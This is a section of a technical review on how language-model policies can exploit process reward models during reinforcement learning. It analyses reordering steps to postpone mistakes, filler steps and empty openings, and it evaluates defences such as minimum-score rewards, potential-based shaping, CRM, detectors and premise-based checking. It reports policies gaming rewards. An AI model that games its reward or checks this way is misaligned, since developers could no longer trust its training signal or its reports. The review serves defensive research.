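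Scoring would take little compute compared with training. With 1,000 questions, two policies and ten extra step orders per answer, the PRM would have to score 22,000 chains. Gao and colleagues scored 8,192 solutions in each training batch for their small models, so the whole test would need fewer scores than three of those batches. Finding the dependencies reliably would be harder, since annotators rejected 11.3% of the reorderings in the study by Shihab and colleagues.

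Cheng and colleagues have released code and models that would be a convenient starting point. But they saved the policy only every 50 steps, and their runs with summed scores collapsed at step 25, so anyone looking for an order effect in those runs would have to repeat the training and save the policy more often.

A more direct experiment would give the policy a finished set of steps and train it only to choose their order, with a program rejecting any order that breaks a dependency. The policy couldn't gain reward by adding, dropping, merging or rewording steps. If its reward rose on new problems, it would have learned a general preference about order from the PRM. This would show whether the PRM's preferences are regular enough for a policy to learn, but not whether ordinary training leads to the same habit.

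## Defences that change how step scores are combined

Developers can respond to reward hacking without retraining the PRM by changing how they combine its step scores. Several research groups have tried this to stop padding and empty answers. None of them set out to stop reordering, but the way scores are combined also determines how much a policy can gain from it.

In the postponed-error example, summing the step scores gave the wrong ten-step chain 3.5 more points when five correct steps were moved ahead of its mistake. That gain disappears if the reward depends only on the lowest score, or only on the change in score from the start of the chain to the end, though order can still matter in other ways.

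### Letting the worst step set the reward

Cheng and colleagues started from a mismatch. Developers who use a PRM to select answers often judge a chain by its lowest step score, but reinforcement learning normally adds the scores up. Their method, PURE, uses the minimum in training too. If w is the position of the lowest score in a chain of n steps, the reward credited to step t is

G(t) = min(r_t, …, r_n) if t ≤ w, and 0 if t > w

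The lowest-scoring step and every step before it get the lowest-scoring step's score, because the earlier steps led up to it. The steps after it get nothing.

To avoid rewriting the training code, Cheng and colleagues transform the scores and then sum them as usual:

r*ᵢ = rᵢ × exp(−rᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(−rⱼ/T)

This gives low scores most of the weight. The temperature T controls how strongly, and as T approaches zero the sum approaches the minimum. The choice of T matters a lot in the postponed-error example, where steps score 0.9 before the mistake and 0.2 from then on:

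| Temperature | Mistake at step 3 | Mistake at step 8 |
|---|---|---|
| Near 0 (exact minimum) | 0.200 | 0.200 |
| 0.1 | 0.200 | 0.201 |
| 1 | 0.277 | 0.576 |

Cheng and colleagues used T = 0.1 in their main experiments, which removes almost all of the gain from moving the mistake back. At T = 1, moving it back still doubles the reward. They chose 0.1 because it gave better accuracy than 0.01 or 1. That comparison is a little doubtful, since the row for 0.1 repeats the figures of a run with a different reward from the main results.

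They trained three models with PRM scores alone, with a verifiable reward alone (1 point if a program finds that the final answer matches the known one), and with both. The runs that used both had known answers for only about 800 of 8,000 problems. The table gives average accuracy on five maths benchmarks.

| Starting model | Untrained | PRM scores | Verifiable reward | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
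| Qwen2.5-7B | 38.6 | 45.6 | 43.8 | 47.6 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 39.5 | 49.3 | 48.3 | 53.3 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 33.5 | 40.3 | 40.6 | 43.3 |

Taking the minimum step score clearly makes PRM scores usable in training, at least for a few hundred steps. Runs with PRM scores also needed only about 30% as many training steps to match the accuracy of the verifiable reward. The smaller differences in accuracy are less certain. The five scores behind the reported average of 49.3 average 48.3, so either the average or one of the scores is wrong. PRM scores alone may therefore only have tied with the verifiable reward on that model. Most of the combined run's lead on that model comes from AMC23, a set of 40 problems, where accuracy was 82.5% instead of 60%. The figures also come from the best version saved during each run, which makes methods that later collapse look better.

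When all the scores are positive, PURE can train a model to favour a worse step over a better one. Suppose the lowest score so far is 0.5 and one step remains. If that step scores 0.8, it comes after the worst step and gets no reward. If it scores 0.3, it becomes the worst step and gets a reward of 0.3. Cheng and colleagues largely avoid this because their PRM gives wrong steps negative scores. A developer whose PRM outputs probabilities could subtract 1 from every score, so that a new lowest score always brings a penalty.

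Taking the minimum can also create an order preference of its own. Suppose the PRM perfectly estimates the chance of success for the earlier policy, which gets one hard step right half the time. If a safe step comes before the hard one, it scores 0.5, so the minimum is 0.5 in a right chain and 0 in a wrong one, for an average of 0.25. If the hard step comes first, every score in a right chain is 1, and the average minimum rises to 0.5. The policy can therefore double its average reward by opening with the hard step, without becoming more accurate. This seems less worrying than rewarding postponed mistakes, because attempting the hard part early isn't a bad habit, but it still rewards order alone. Taking the mean of the same PRM's scores avoids the problem. So does taking the minimum with a PRM that perfectly scores whether the chain is correct so far, since the average minimum is then 0.5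 wherever the hard step comes.

### Rewarding changes in the score

Another approach is to reward each step for how much it changes the score. Write V₀ for the PRM's score of the question alone and Vₖ for its score after step k. Step k then earns Vₖ − Vₖ₋₁, and the rewards along the chain add up to

(V₁ − V₀) + (V₂ − V₁) + … + (Vₙ − Vₙ₋₁) = Vₙ − V₀

Each intermediate score is added once and subtracted once, so only the first and last scores remain. If the PRM doesn't score the question alone, the sum starts from the first step's score and equals Vₙ − V₁.

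In the postponed-error example, the last score minus the first is 0.2 − 0.9 = −0.7 wherever the mistake falls between them. This difference counts the drop in score once, whereas the plain sum counts it again at every later step.

Subtracting the score of the bare question, V₀, from the last step's score is safer than subtracting the first step's score. If the mistake comes first, every step scores 0.2, and the last score minus the first is zero. A policy could therefore avoid the penalty by putting its riskiest independent step first. Subtracting V₀ prevents this because reordering the steps can't change it.

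Discounting can prevent the middle scores from cancelling. With γ = 0.9, the drop of 0.7 lowers the total reward by 0.57 at step 3 but by only 0.33 at step 8, so delaying the mistake again increases the total. Giving step k a reward of γVₖ − Vₖ₋₁ restores the cancellation, and the discounted total becomes γⁿVₙ − V₀.

This is the formula for potential-based reward shaping, which Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell introduced in 1999. As *Linking Process to Outcome* restates it, a designer starts with an original reward R and adds a term based on a potential Φ, which is any function of the current state:

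R′ = R + γΦ(next state) − Φ(current state)

The extra reward in potential-based shaping can speed up learning, but it can't change which policies are optimal. For a written chain, the state is the prefix, and the PRM's score can serve as the potential.

Potential-based shaping would be a very strong defence against reordering, but its full guarantee requires the designer to give every finished chain the same potential, usually zero. The shaping terms add up to the final potential minus the starting one, so if the final potential differs between finished chains, the policy can gain by raising it. When the final potential is fixed, the PRM's scores add the same amount to every answer to a question, whatever the order of its steps, and the original reward alone determines which answer is best. The designer therefore needs an original reward worth optimising, such as a check of the final answer,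 because without one every finished answer to a question would earn the same total.

### Clip and Delta

Gao and colleagues use differences with the opposite sign. They proposed two changes to the step scores, after the run in which their policy padded its answers with meaningless steps. The first, Clip, caps each score at a threshold η and subtracts the threshold:

Clip: reward for step k = min(rₖ − η, 0)

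Steps that score above the threshold earn nothing, so adding good-looking filler no longer pays. Steps below it cost something.

Clip does little to prevent reward gains from postponing errors. With a threshold of 0.8, chosen here for illustration, each step before the mistake scores 0, and the mistake and each later step score −0.6. The total is −4.8 with the mistake at step 3 and −1.8 with the mistake at step 8. Reordering therefore still raises the total by 3.0 points, compared with 3.5 under the plain sum.

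Delta subtracts the *next* step's score from the current one. In a chain of K steps:

- steps 1 to K − 2 earn rₖ − rₖ₊₁
- step K − 1 earns its own score
- step K earns nothing from the PRM, because the reward for a correct answer covers it

Here the sum reduces to the first step's score, r₁, rather than the last score minus the first. Adding the reward for a correct answer gives a total of αr₁ + Correct, where α is the weight of the PRM scores. In the postponed-error example, the PRM contributes 0.9 for both orders, so the total no longer rewards postponing the mistake. However, it does reward a high-scoring first step, and restating the question may be enough to get one.

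However, training credits each step with the sum of the rewards from that step onwards, not the total for the whole solution. Gao and colleagues show that under Delta, this sum is αrₖ + Correct for each step k before the last, so the step is trained on its own score plus the result. The subtraction that would cancel step k's score is part of the previous step's reward, so step k's sum doesn't include it.

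Delta still gives the policy a reason to put off hard steps. Suppose a PRM scores each step 1 while the chain is correct and 0 once it contains an error, and the policy can next write either a safe step or a hard one that it gets right half the time. The safe step earns 1 and the hard step earns 0.5 on average, while the chance of a correct answer is the same either way. Delta therefore pushes the policy towards the safe step, even though the order affects the average total only if the hard step comes first in the chain. This effect is fairly weak in the setup that Gao and colleagues used, where α is 1 and a correct answer earns 5.

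Ordinary differences between successive scores don't have this flaw. The rewards from step k onwards add up to Vₙ − Vₖ₋₁. Since Vₖ₋₁ is already fixed when the policy writes step k, only the final score, Vₙ, can influence the choice of step.

Gao and colleagues tested their changes on the MATH benchmark with Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct. "Greedy" means the policy always picks the most likely next token, and "sampled" means it picks at random according to the probabilities it assigns.

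| Training reward | Greedy accuracy | Sampled accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers only | 30.58 | 27.05 |
| With Clip | 30.30 | 28.40 |
| With Delta | 30.68 | 27.96 |
| With Clip, then Delta | 31.44 | 28.20 |

All three versions prevented the collapse to 11.2% caused by using the raw scores. There is less evidence that they make PRM scores useful, because their advantage over rewarding correct answers alone is much smaller. Across six models, Clip and Delta together raised sampled accuracy on MATH by 0.4 to 1.8 points over that baseline and changed greedy accuracy by between −0.4 and +0.9 points.

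In separate tests on artificial solutions, Gao and colleagues examined only repetition and didn't rearrange any steps. Both methods limited the reward for nonsense steps at the end and for a repeated step in the middle. Dividing the scores by the number of steps, or subtracting a fixed penalty for each step, could still favour some kinds of repetition.

### Progress rewards

Setlur and colleagues use differences with the ordinary sign. They reward a step for the change it makes in the chance of reaching the correct answer:

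A(step h) = Q(after step h) − Q(before step h)

Q is the success rate of a separate model, the prover, when it completes the solution from a given point. The first step's change is measured from the question alone, so the changes in Q add up to the final success rate minus the initial one.

The choice of prover matters because no step can change the chance of success of a prover that always succeeds or always fails. Setlur and colleagues often use a best-of-K prover, which succeeds if at least one of K attempts is correct. Suppose a step raises the chance of success in a single attempt from 10% to 20%. With four attempts, the chance rises more, from 34% to 59%. With 32, it rises only from 97% to almost 100%. In their search experiments with a small Gemma model, four attempts worked better than two or 32.

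In reinforcement learning, adding the progress reward to an outcome reward raised accuracy by more than 7 points over the outcome reward alone, and the smaller of the two models tested learned about six times as efficiently. When the reward was the prover's success rate itself instead of the change in it, the policy learned to open its answers with "REPHRASE THE PROBLEM", the kind of empty first step that progress rewards are meant to discourage.

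Progress rewards remove the gain from postponing a mistake, since a drop in the success rate counts only once. But training credits each step only with its own progress, not that of later steps, so the cancellation of progress rewards along the chain doesn't by itself determine what the policy learns.

Suppose the prover would complete a solution correctly half the time, while the policy gets the one hard step right 70% of the time. Attempting that step earns an average progress of 0.7 − 0.5 = 0.2, and a safe step earns 0. The policy's own chance of success is 70% whichever step it writes first, so only the progress differs, and training favours doing the hard step now. With the weight of 5 that Setlur and colleagues used for their 2B model, the difference in reward is 5 × 0.2 = 1. If the policy were worse than the prover at the hard step, training would favour putting it off.

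In their runs, the policy soon became better than the fixed prover, so any such effect would probably move hard steps earlier. They report no measurements of step order. Faster learning may well outweigh a harmless tendency of this kind.

### Tying each step to the outcome

*Linking Process to Outcome* applies the idea of a potential to the probability that a chain is still correct. Its method, Conditional Reward Modeling (CRM), trains a model to predict h(t), the probability that the chain goes wrong at step t given that it hasn't gone wrong before. The method then proceeds as follows:

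1. The probability of getting past step t without a mistake, given a correct chain so far, is 1 − h(t).
2. Multiplying these probabilities gives S(t), the probability that the chain has no mistake up to step t.
3. The reward for step t is log(1 − h(t)), which is the change in log S.
4. The rewards along the whole chain add up to log S(T), where T is the last step.

The training objective raises S(T) for chains with correct answers and lowers it for the others. For wrong chains, it also raises the probability that the first mistake happened at the labelled step. Linking the scores to the outcome wasn't enough by itself. Without the step labels, best-of-N accuracy on MATH500 fell from 47.0% with eight candidates to 38.2% with 128, whereas the full method's accuracy rose from 53.0% to 56.6% over the same range.

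The researchers then trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with different rewards. The averages below cover the six maths benchmarks in their results.

| Reward | PRM scores only | With a check of the final answer |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary PRM | 36.9 | not given |
| PURE | 42.2 | 46.7 |
| CRM | 48.5 | 49.7 |
| Answer check alone | – | 43.7 |

CRM did better than the answer check on all six benchmarks, without using known answers during this stage. With the ordinary PRM, the reward rose quickly while the policy wrote repetitive text, which didn't happen with CRM. CRM's lead over PURE is harder to judge because PURE's score depends on the training setup. PURE reached 76.0% on MATH500 here but 81.8% in the experiments by Cheng and colleagues with the same starting model. AIME24 also has only 30 problems. CRM solved 13 of them (43.3%), and adding the answer check lowered that to 10.

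The paper justifies the reward by the guarantee for potential-based shaping, but that guarantee doesn't protect CRM when CRM is used alone. The original reward is zero at the intermediate steps and there is no answer check at the end, so the policy's whole reward comes from the final potential, log S(T). CRM therefore depends on S(T) being right, and a reordering that raises S(T) raises the reward.

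Whether postponing a mistake raises the total reward depends on how the model scores the steps after it. Suppose a ten-step chain contains one mistake, and 1 − h is 0.9 for a correct step and 0.2 for the mistake. The total reward is the sum of ln(1 − h) over all steps. If the value returns to 0.9 after the mistake, the total is −2.56 wherever the mistake occurs, so reordering gains nothing. But if the value stays at 0.2, moving the mistake from step 3 to step 8 raises the total from −13.1 to −5.6.

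Neither the definition of h(t) nor the training objective determines which of these will happen. The definition assumes that no mistake has occurred yet. In the objective, the term that locates the mistake leaves out later steps, and the term that lowers S(T) can also lower their values. A plot of S(t) wouldn't help, because S(t) is a product of factors below 1 and can only fall. A researcher would have to look at the individual values of h(t) after known mistakes.

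CRM's scores also depend on the preceding text by design. An ordinary PRM takes the earlier steps as input too, although the paper contrasts CRM with PRMs that score steps "in isolation". CRM changes how the scores are combined, but nothing in its objective makes S(T) equal for two valid orders of the same steps. The paper's main reward-hacking tests measure length and repetition rather than sensitivity to order.

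### Position weights and correct prefixes

Weighting steps by position removes the gain only if nearly all the weight falls on the last step. Under the S-shaped weights that Zhong and colleagues use in P2S, the postponed-error example scores 0.32 when the mistake is at step 3 and 0.68 when it is at step 8. These scores are almost the same as under the plain mean, because the weights level off after the first few positions.

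VPPO, the method from *Save the Good Prefix* that rewards the correct steps before the first mistake, may even encourage models to postpone mistakes. If a chain has two correct steps before its first mistake, moving five later correct steps ahead of that mistake extends the rewarded part to seven steps. The total reward also rises, unless the method divides a fixed amount among those steps. VPPO sensibly aims to avoid punishing good work in a failed answer, but the length of the correct prefix measures good work only if the order of the steps is fixed.

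### The scores themselves still depend on order

When the PRM's scores depend on the prefix, the reward can still depend on step order under both the minimum and the difference rules. The middle scores cancel when the differences are summed, but the earlier text still affects the final score. If swapping two early steps raises the final score from 0.80 to 0.86, the sum of the differences also rises by 0.06.

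Relying on one step's score can increase the gain from searching over step orders. Suppose reordering shifts each of ten step scores by an independent random amount with a standard deviation of 0.05. The shifts partly cancel in the mean, so its standard deviation is only 0.016. Choosing the best of ten orders would then raise the mean by about 0.024, but the final step's score by about 0.077. Real shifts are probably correlated, which would narrow this gap. Still, a rule that protects against postponed errors may offer less protection against random variation.

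Shihab and colleagues could use the step scores they already have to test the minimum, Clip, Delta, and the last score minus the first on their reordered chains. Only the version that starts from the bare question would need one extra score per question. CRM and progress rewards would need their own models.

### Checking the final answer

Most of these methods work better with a reward for correct answers. The simplest form adds a bonus to the process reward if the final answer is right. CRM adds the bonus at the last step, and Cheng and colleagues add it for the 10% of their problems that have known answers.

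The bonus limits the damage from order effects. In the earlier selection example, a wrong chain with a postponed mistake beat a correct chain by 0.69 to 0.65 under the mean. A bonus of 1 raises the correct chain's score to 1.65, so it wins. For any process reward between 0 and 1, a bonus above 1 guarantees that a correct answer beats a wrong one. No fixed bonus guarantees this for a plain sum, because the sum can grow with the number of steps.

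But the bonus can't separate two answers that are both right or both wrong. If RLOO or GRPO samples eight answers per question, all eight are wrong 66% of the time on a problem the policy solves in 5% of attempts, and all eight are right 43% of the time on one it solves in 90%. In these cases, the PRM's scores alone determine which answers training reinforces, so the bonus does nothing to offset any bias toward particular step orders.

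The bonus also works less well against reordering than against the failures that Cheng and colleagues observed. A policy that learns to write "Thank you." loses the bonus on every problem with a known answer. Since the same policy writes all the answers, training on 800 checked problems can discourage the habit on the other 7,200. But rearranging the steps doesn't lose the bonus as long as the answers stay right. Checking more answers wouldn't change that, unless the new order also made the policy more likely to make mistakes as it wrote.

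## Defences that detect reordering or train for correct order

Checking the final answer can't catch a reordering that leaves the answer correct, so some defences check the order of the steps. The simplest are detectors that try to flag manipulated chains. Shihab and colleagues tested three on Math-Shepherd, and the best caught about a third of the reordered chains.

### Three detectors

| Detector | Flags an altered chain if | Reordered chains flagged | Honest chains flagged |
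|---|---|---|---|
| Critic ensemble | the lower of its PRM score and the Llama critic's verdict (0 or 1) is more than 10% above the original chain's PRM score | 34% | 6% |
| Conformal abstention | its PRM score falls outside a limit set from honest chains | 0% | 1% |
| Length-normalised flag | its PRM score, minus 0.02 per step, is more than 10% above the same figure for the original chain | 22% | 5% |

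With these rates, the critic ensemble would be hard to use in practice. Suppose a policy reorders the steps in 100 of 1,000 chains to gain reward. The ensemble would flag 34 of those chains and 54 of the 900 honest ones, so most of the chains it flagged would be honest.

The first and third rules also need the original chain. It is available when an experimenter does the reordering, but there is no original during training because the policy writes each chain only once, in whatever order it has learned.

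The published rules don't fit the published results well either. The critic ensemble takes the lower of two values, so its score can never exceed the PRM score. It can therefore flag only chains whose PRM score rose by more than 10%, which were 32.8% of the reordered chains in the main experiment. The reported 34% is close enough that sampling could explain the difference. The 6% false-alarm rate is harder to explain. An honest chain compared with itself can't beat its own score by 10%, so the false alarms must come from some other comparison.

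The critic ensemble also fails to flag wrong chains that the critic correctly rejects. The critic scores such a chain 0, so the lower value is 0 and the rule raises no alarm. The rule flags only inflated chains that the critic accepts. Using the lower value as the reward would make more sense, because chains that the critic rejects would then earn nothing. But the critic isn't very reliable, since its correlation with correctness is only 0.34. If half the chains are correct and its mistakes are evenly split, it is right about two thirds of the time.

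Conformal abstention, as written, flags chains with unusually low scores, so it can't detect inflation. It takes the negative of each honest chain's score, finds the 95th percentile of these values and flags any chain whose negated score is above it. These are the chains that score below about 95% of honest ones, so by design the rule should flag about 5% of honest chains, not 1%. Shihab and colleagues attribute its failure to the altered chains not scoring above the honest range, but that would be relevant only if the rule flagged high scores. Reversing the rule wouldn't help much, because a wrong chain that rises from 0.4 to 0.6 would still pass, while the highest-scoring honest chains would be flagged.

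The length rule has the opposite problem, because it should have caught more. Reordering leaves the number of steps k unchanged, so the rule flags a reordered chain if

S(reordered) > 1.1 × S(original) − 0.002k

For a ten-step chain that starts at 0.60, the limit is 0.64, below the ordinary inflation threshold of 0.66. The rule should therefore flag every chain in the 32.8% and some others, but the figure in the table is 22%. Shihab and colleagues write that length normalisation can't address reordering. That is true of a length penalty in the reward, which takes the same amount off every order, but not of the detector they define. The released code may show which rules the experiment used.

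### Scoring a chain in several orders

A developer who has no original chain to compare against can create comparisons by reordering the policy's chain. The developer works out which steps depend on which, samples several orders that respect those dependencies, scores each one and uses the mean as the chain's reward. If the mean covers every valid order, the reward is exactly position-invariant, because any valid ordering of the same steps leads to the same set of scores.

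In the postponed-error example, suppose that the seven correct steps and the mistake don't use one another's results, that one later step uses the mistake, and that the final step uses everything. The mistake then has 2.33 correct steps before it on average, and the mean score over all admissible orders is 0.36. The policy gets this score whichever order it writes, instead of 0.34 with the mistake at step 3 or 0.69 with the mistake at step 8. The competing correct chain scores 0.65, which is higher than the flawed chain's score in any order.

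That example has 181,440 admissible orders, so the developer has to score a sample of them. If random order effects have a standard deviation of 0.05, averaging ten independent orders reduces it to 0.016. The average should leave out the policy's own order, because including it as one of the ten would preserve a tenth of any advantage the policy gained from reordering. For reinforcement learning, the developer can average each step's scores across the sampled orders and assign that average to the step at its position in the policy's original output.

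Taking the minimum over orders is stricter, since a chain then needs a good score in every sampled order. But it also penalises chains whose steps can be reordered. With the same random effects, the lowest score among ten orders is 0.077 below the average, while a strictly sequential chain has only one order and so has no such penalty. A policy could raise its reward by adding needless references between steps, which would leave fewer orders to sample.

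The compute required grows with the number of orders. Using ten orders per answer means scoring ten times as many chains, and each answer needs its own dependency graph.

Errors in that graph are the main weakness. If the program misses a dependency, it will produce invalid orders, and a good PRM will give them low scores. The policy then loses reward for sound reasoning. In the sample that annotators checked for Shihab and colleagues, 11.3% of the orders were invalid. At that rate, if errors were independent, about 70% of chains would have at least one invalid order among ten. But one missed dependency can invalidate many orders of the same chain, so the errors would probably affect fewer chains more severely. A single invalid order changes the mean score only a little but can determine the minimum. If the program instead adds a dependency that doesn't exist, it rules out valid orders and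 lets the policy keep part of its advantage from reordering.

Averaging can also hide bad reasoning. If a chain opens with "a + b = 10" before either value exists, sorting the steps into valid orders repairs the chain, and the resulting score is too high for the order the policy wrote. The developer has to check that original order first and reject it if a step comes before something it depends on.

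Nobody appears to have tested this defence. The chains that Shihab and colleagues reordered would be a convenient place to start, because those chains already have dependency graphs.

### Training the PRM on reordered chains

A developer could add reordered chains to the PRM's training data instead of scoring every answer several times. This takes extra work up front but no extra computation when the PRM is in use. The hard part is deciding how to label the reordered steps.

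When a developer reorders a chain, a label that marks whether a step is right given the results it uses can move with the step. The developer has to recalculate labels that cover the whole prefix, because a correct step changes from wrong to right when it moves ahead of the mistake. Labels based on sampled completions need new samples. With eight completions per step, as in Math-Shepherd, each new order of a ten-step chain would take up to 80 completions.

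Recalculating prefix labels would not stop a policy from postponing mistakes, because the labels would still be high before a mistake and low after it, so a later mistake would give a higher mean score. Training on reordered data can remove a PRM's accidental biases, such as lower scores for unusual orders, but not an order effect that is already in the labels.

A PRM that estimates the chance of success should give about the same score after "a = 6, b = 4" as after "b = 4, a = 6". Its training could therefore penalise any difference between the scores of two prefixes that contain the same steps in different admissible orders.

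If a PRM met this requirement perfectly, neither the last step's score nor that score minus the bare question's score would depend on the order of the steps, because the last score comes after all of them. The mean score could still depend on it, since different orders produce different partial solutions. This defence would therefore work best with the difference-based rewards described earlier.

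The training data would also need invalid orders with low labels, or the PRM might learn to ignore order completely. Errors in the dependency graph would be harmful here too, because each invalid order that the program mislabels as valid teaches the PRM to accept an unsupported step. There appear to be no published tests of a PRM trained this way on reordered chains.

### Judging each step by its premises

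A PRM could also score each step without reading the steps that it doesn't use. Mukherjee, Chinta and colleagues (2025), in *Premise-Augmented Reasoning Chains Improve Error Identification in Math Reasoning with LLMs*, tried this with general-purpose language models as checkers. They define a step's premises as the smallest set of earlier steps from which a reader can verify it. Their method has four parts:

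1. A language model picks out the premises of each step.
2. It checks the step on its own for mathematical errors.
3. It checks whether the step follows from its premises, without seeing the rest of the chain.
4. A program traces the links between steps and marks any valid step with a wrong premise as an "accumulation error".

This is close to how a good scorer should treat order. In the three-step example, "b = 5 − 1 = 4" has no premises, so it gets the same check whether it comes first or second. The step "a + b = 10" has two premises, and if it comes first, neither precedes it, so the checker can reject it.

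Mukherjee and colleagues tested the method on solutions to maths problems, some with natural mistakes and some with planted ones. The table shows how accurately each model classified steps as correct, wrong or accumulation errors.

| Model | GSM8K, all earlier steps | GSM8K, premises only | MATH, all earlier steps | MATH, premises only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 58.6 | 64.5 | 60.2 | 54.9 |
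| Llama 3.1 70B | 71.4 | 81.9 | 69.8 | 75.5 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 63.1 | 80.6 | 67.5 | 77.3 |
| GPT-4o | 68.5 | 79.8 | 66.5 | 76.5 |

The larger models clearly improved, above all on accumulation errors. In wrong GSM8K solutions, the 70B Llama model recognised 12% of these errors when it read all earlier steps and 57.5% when it read only the premises it had picked out. But it also rejected more good work, and its accuracy on correct MATH solutions fell from 96.2% to 77.9%, which would be a serious fault in a training reward. Another language model, o1-preview, produced the reference labels. The researchers checked 71 samples by hand and disagreed with 4 of its premise labels and 5 of its error labels.

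The method depends on finding all the premises. Mukherjee and colleagues point out that an extra premise does little harm, while a missing one can make a step, and the steps that build on it, impossible to verify. The 70B Llama model found about 97% of the premises on both GSM8K and MATH, but the 7B Qwen model found only 64% and 60%, respectively. If a model has a 90% chance of finding each premise, and the chances are independent, it has only a 73% chance of finding all the premises of a step that has three.

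Asking about each pair of steps separately doesn't clearly help. On correct GSM8K solutions, it raised the share of premises that GPT-4o found from 94% to 99% but lowered the share of its picks that were right from 89% to 75%. The number of queries also grows with the square of the chain's length, and a ten-step chain already has 45 pairs.

Some sensitivity to order could also remain. In the standard version, the model reads the whole prefix when it picks out premises, so reordering the steps might change which premises it finds. The experiments varied how much of the chain the checker read but not the order of the steps, so they don't measure this effect.

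Premise-based checking can make a reward independent of step order, but the reward can still favour a wrong chain over a correct one. In the postponed-error example, seven steps are correct on their own premises, and three are wrong or depend on the mistake. If the correct steps score 0.9 and the other three score 0.2, the mean is 0.69 in every admissible order, so the policy gains nothing by moving the mistake. However, even in its original order, the wrong chain now scores higher than the correct chain, which scores 0.65. A developer would still need to use the minimum step score or check the final answer to rank the correct chain first.

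*Graph of Verification* (2025) takes a similar approach, treating conclusions as nodes in a graph, each only as sound as its premises. *Dependency-Aware Reward Shaping for Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) applies the idea to training agents. It breaks a task into requirements, some of which depend on others. A step can establish, break or repair a requirement, and it earns less reward if its progress depends on an unresolved error. Progress that doesn't depend on the error would keep its full credit whether it came before or after the error, so moving it should not increase the reward. The graph comes from rules written for each kind of task, and free-form maths solutions don't have such rules.

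### Rewarding chains that depend on their order

Other researchers train the policy itself with a reward that depends partly on step order, which can create new incentives. They weren't trying to stop policies from exploiting a PRM.

*CRoS*, from October 2026, addresses models that reach an answer without relying on the reasoning they write. Its premise is that if the answer really comes from the chain, scrambling the chain should make the answer less likely. The method scores a chain of at least four lines as follows:

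1. Draw two random orders of the lines whose Kendall correlation with the original is at most 0.3, where 1 means the same order and −1 the reverse.
2. Let a frozen copy of the starting model read each version, and record ℓ, the average log probability per token that it gives to the original answer.
3. Subtract the average ℓ of the scrambled versions from the ℓ of the original chain.

A correct answer earns 1 point. The method then ranks the correct answers to the same question by the result of step 3 and adjusts their scores by amounts ranging from −0.3 for the lowest to +0.3 for the highest. Wrong answers don't get this adjustment.

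The researchers trained Gemma-3-4B, a small model from Google, on two kinds of puzzle and tested it on five others. Accuracy was 46.8%, compared with 41.8% after training on correct answers alone. With 500 test problems of each kind instead of 100, the gap shrank from 5 points to 1.3 (44.9% against 43.6%), so the first figure probably overstates the gain. A 12B model gained 2 points on the smaller test. The 4B model's responses also acknowledged more often that a planted hint had changed the answer, in 34.0% of cases compared with 18.8%.

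The same training made the model follow wrong hints 21.8% of the time instead of 13.9%. The model also refused fewer questions on three tests of when a model should decline to answer. The researchers suggest that a model that relies more on its chain is also more likely to carry a bad idea from it into its answer.

In a side experiment, they measured the effect of position directly by inserting a sentence that gave away the answer at different points in the chain. Depending on where the sentence was, the score from Early Answering, an older reward that cuts the chain short and checks whether the answer changes, varied between 0.25 and 0.68, while the *CRoS* score varied only between 0.07 and 0.12. A reward based on cutting chains short could therefore teach a policy to delay the key information, which is close to order manipulation.

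But *CRoS* tends to favour solutions whose steps must come in a fixed order. Two correct chains can solve the same problem, one as a strict sequence and the other as several independent calculations. Scrambling the independent calculations should do little harm, so the second chain will tend to rank lower, although its reasoning is just as good. If these are the only two correct answers, the first chain gets +0.3 and the second gets −0.3, however small the difference between their scores.

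The scrambles also ignore dependencies between steps, which makes the score harder to interpret. In a four-step chain where three independent calculations feed a final step, 15 of the 24 possible orders differ enough from the original to qualify, and 14 of those move the final step away from the end. The score therefore mostly reflects the effect of placing the conclusion too early.

A policy might also learn wording that depends more on the order of the steps. "Adding the last two results gives 10" is harder to follow after scrambling than "a + b = 10", so it could earn more reward for the same reasoning. The averaging defence needs a program that finds dependencies by tracking variables, and this wording would also defeat that program. The researchers measured chain length and how many steps were informative, and found no sign of the shortened, less informative chains that some older rewards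 produced. They didn't measure whether the wording had become more dependent on order.

### Rewarding only the order that matters

Wang, Gao and Ke (2025) reward order more directly in *Masked-and-Reordered Self-Supervision for Reinforcement Learning from Verifiable Rewards*. Their method, MR-RLVR, first trains the policy on existing solutions, with one exercise in filling in missing formulas and another in putting shuffled steps back in order. The reward for reordering is the fraction of steps that the policy returns to their original positions. A second stage trains the policy on ordinary problems and rewards only correct final answers.

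With Qwen2.5-3B, single-attempt accuracy was 65.9% on MATH500 and 40.8% on AMC23, compared with 63.3% and 36.1% after GRPO training on correct answers alone. A 1.5B DeepSeek model gained at most 1.3 points on any of the four benchmarks. The main results don't separate the two exercises, so they can't show how much the reordering contributed. The extra stage of training may also account for part of the gain.

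Exact positions are a poor measure of valid order. If the original solution calculates a, then b, then a + b, a policy that calculates b first has made no mistake but gets only one of three steps in the expected place. *Rewarding Structural Conformance of Reasoning using Process Mining* (Lee, Park and colleagues, 2025) has a similar problem. It compares the policy's sequence of activities, such as "apply theorem" or "check validity", with a stronger model's, so a good solution that does the same things in another order can lose reward. The results also varied with the training algorithm. The average over five benchmarks fell from 22.3 to 20.8 with PPO but rose from 19.9 to 22.5 with GRPO. The paper reports a much larger rise, from 17.2 to 32.5, with GSPO, a related algorithm. However, 32.5 matches the average over all seven benchmarks in the table, and the average over the same five would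 be 30.7.

Counting only the dependencies avoids this problem. *Curriculum Proof Repair with Learned Counterexamples* (Sun, Yang and Pei, 2026) does this for a model that repairs proofs about computer programs. The proofs contain loop invariants, which are facts that stay true each time a loop repeats, and proving one invariant may require another. The order part of the reward is the share of these dependencies in which the required invariant comes first. Invariants with no dependency between them can come in any order, and the reward ignores pairs in which each depends on the other.

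Applied to the three-step example, the two rules give these rewards:

| Order | Valid? | Share of exact positions | Share of dependencies respected |
|---|---|---|---|
| a, b, a + b | yes | 1 | 1 |
| b, a, a + b | yes | 1/3 | 1 |
| a, a + b, b | no | 1/3 | 1/2 |
| a + b, a, b | no | 0 | 0 |

The exact-position rule scores the valid swap no higher than an invalid order. The dependency rule gives both valid orders full marks, so the policy earns no extra reward for producing one rather than the other.

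Adding the dependency reward raised the repair rate by 7.9 percentage points over training on the proof checker's pass or fail result alone. Rewarding order may not account for all of the gain, because Sun and colleagues multiply the order term by the share of the reference proof's invariants that the model wrote, which also encourages more complete proofs.

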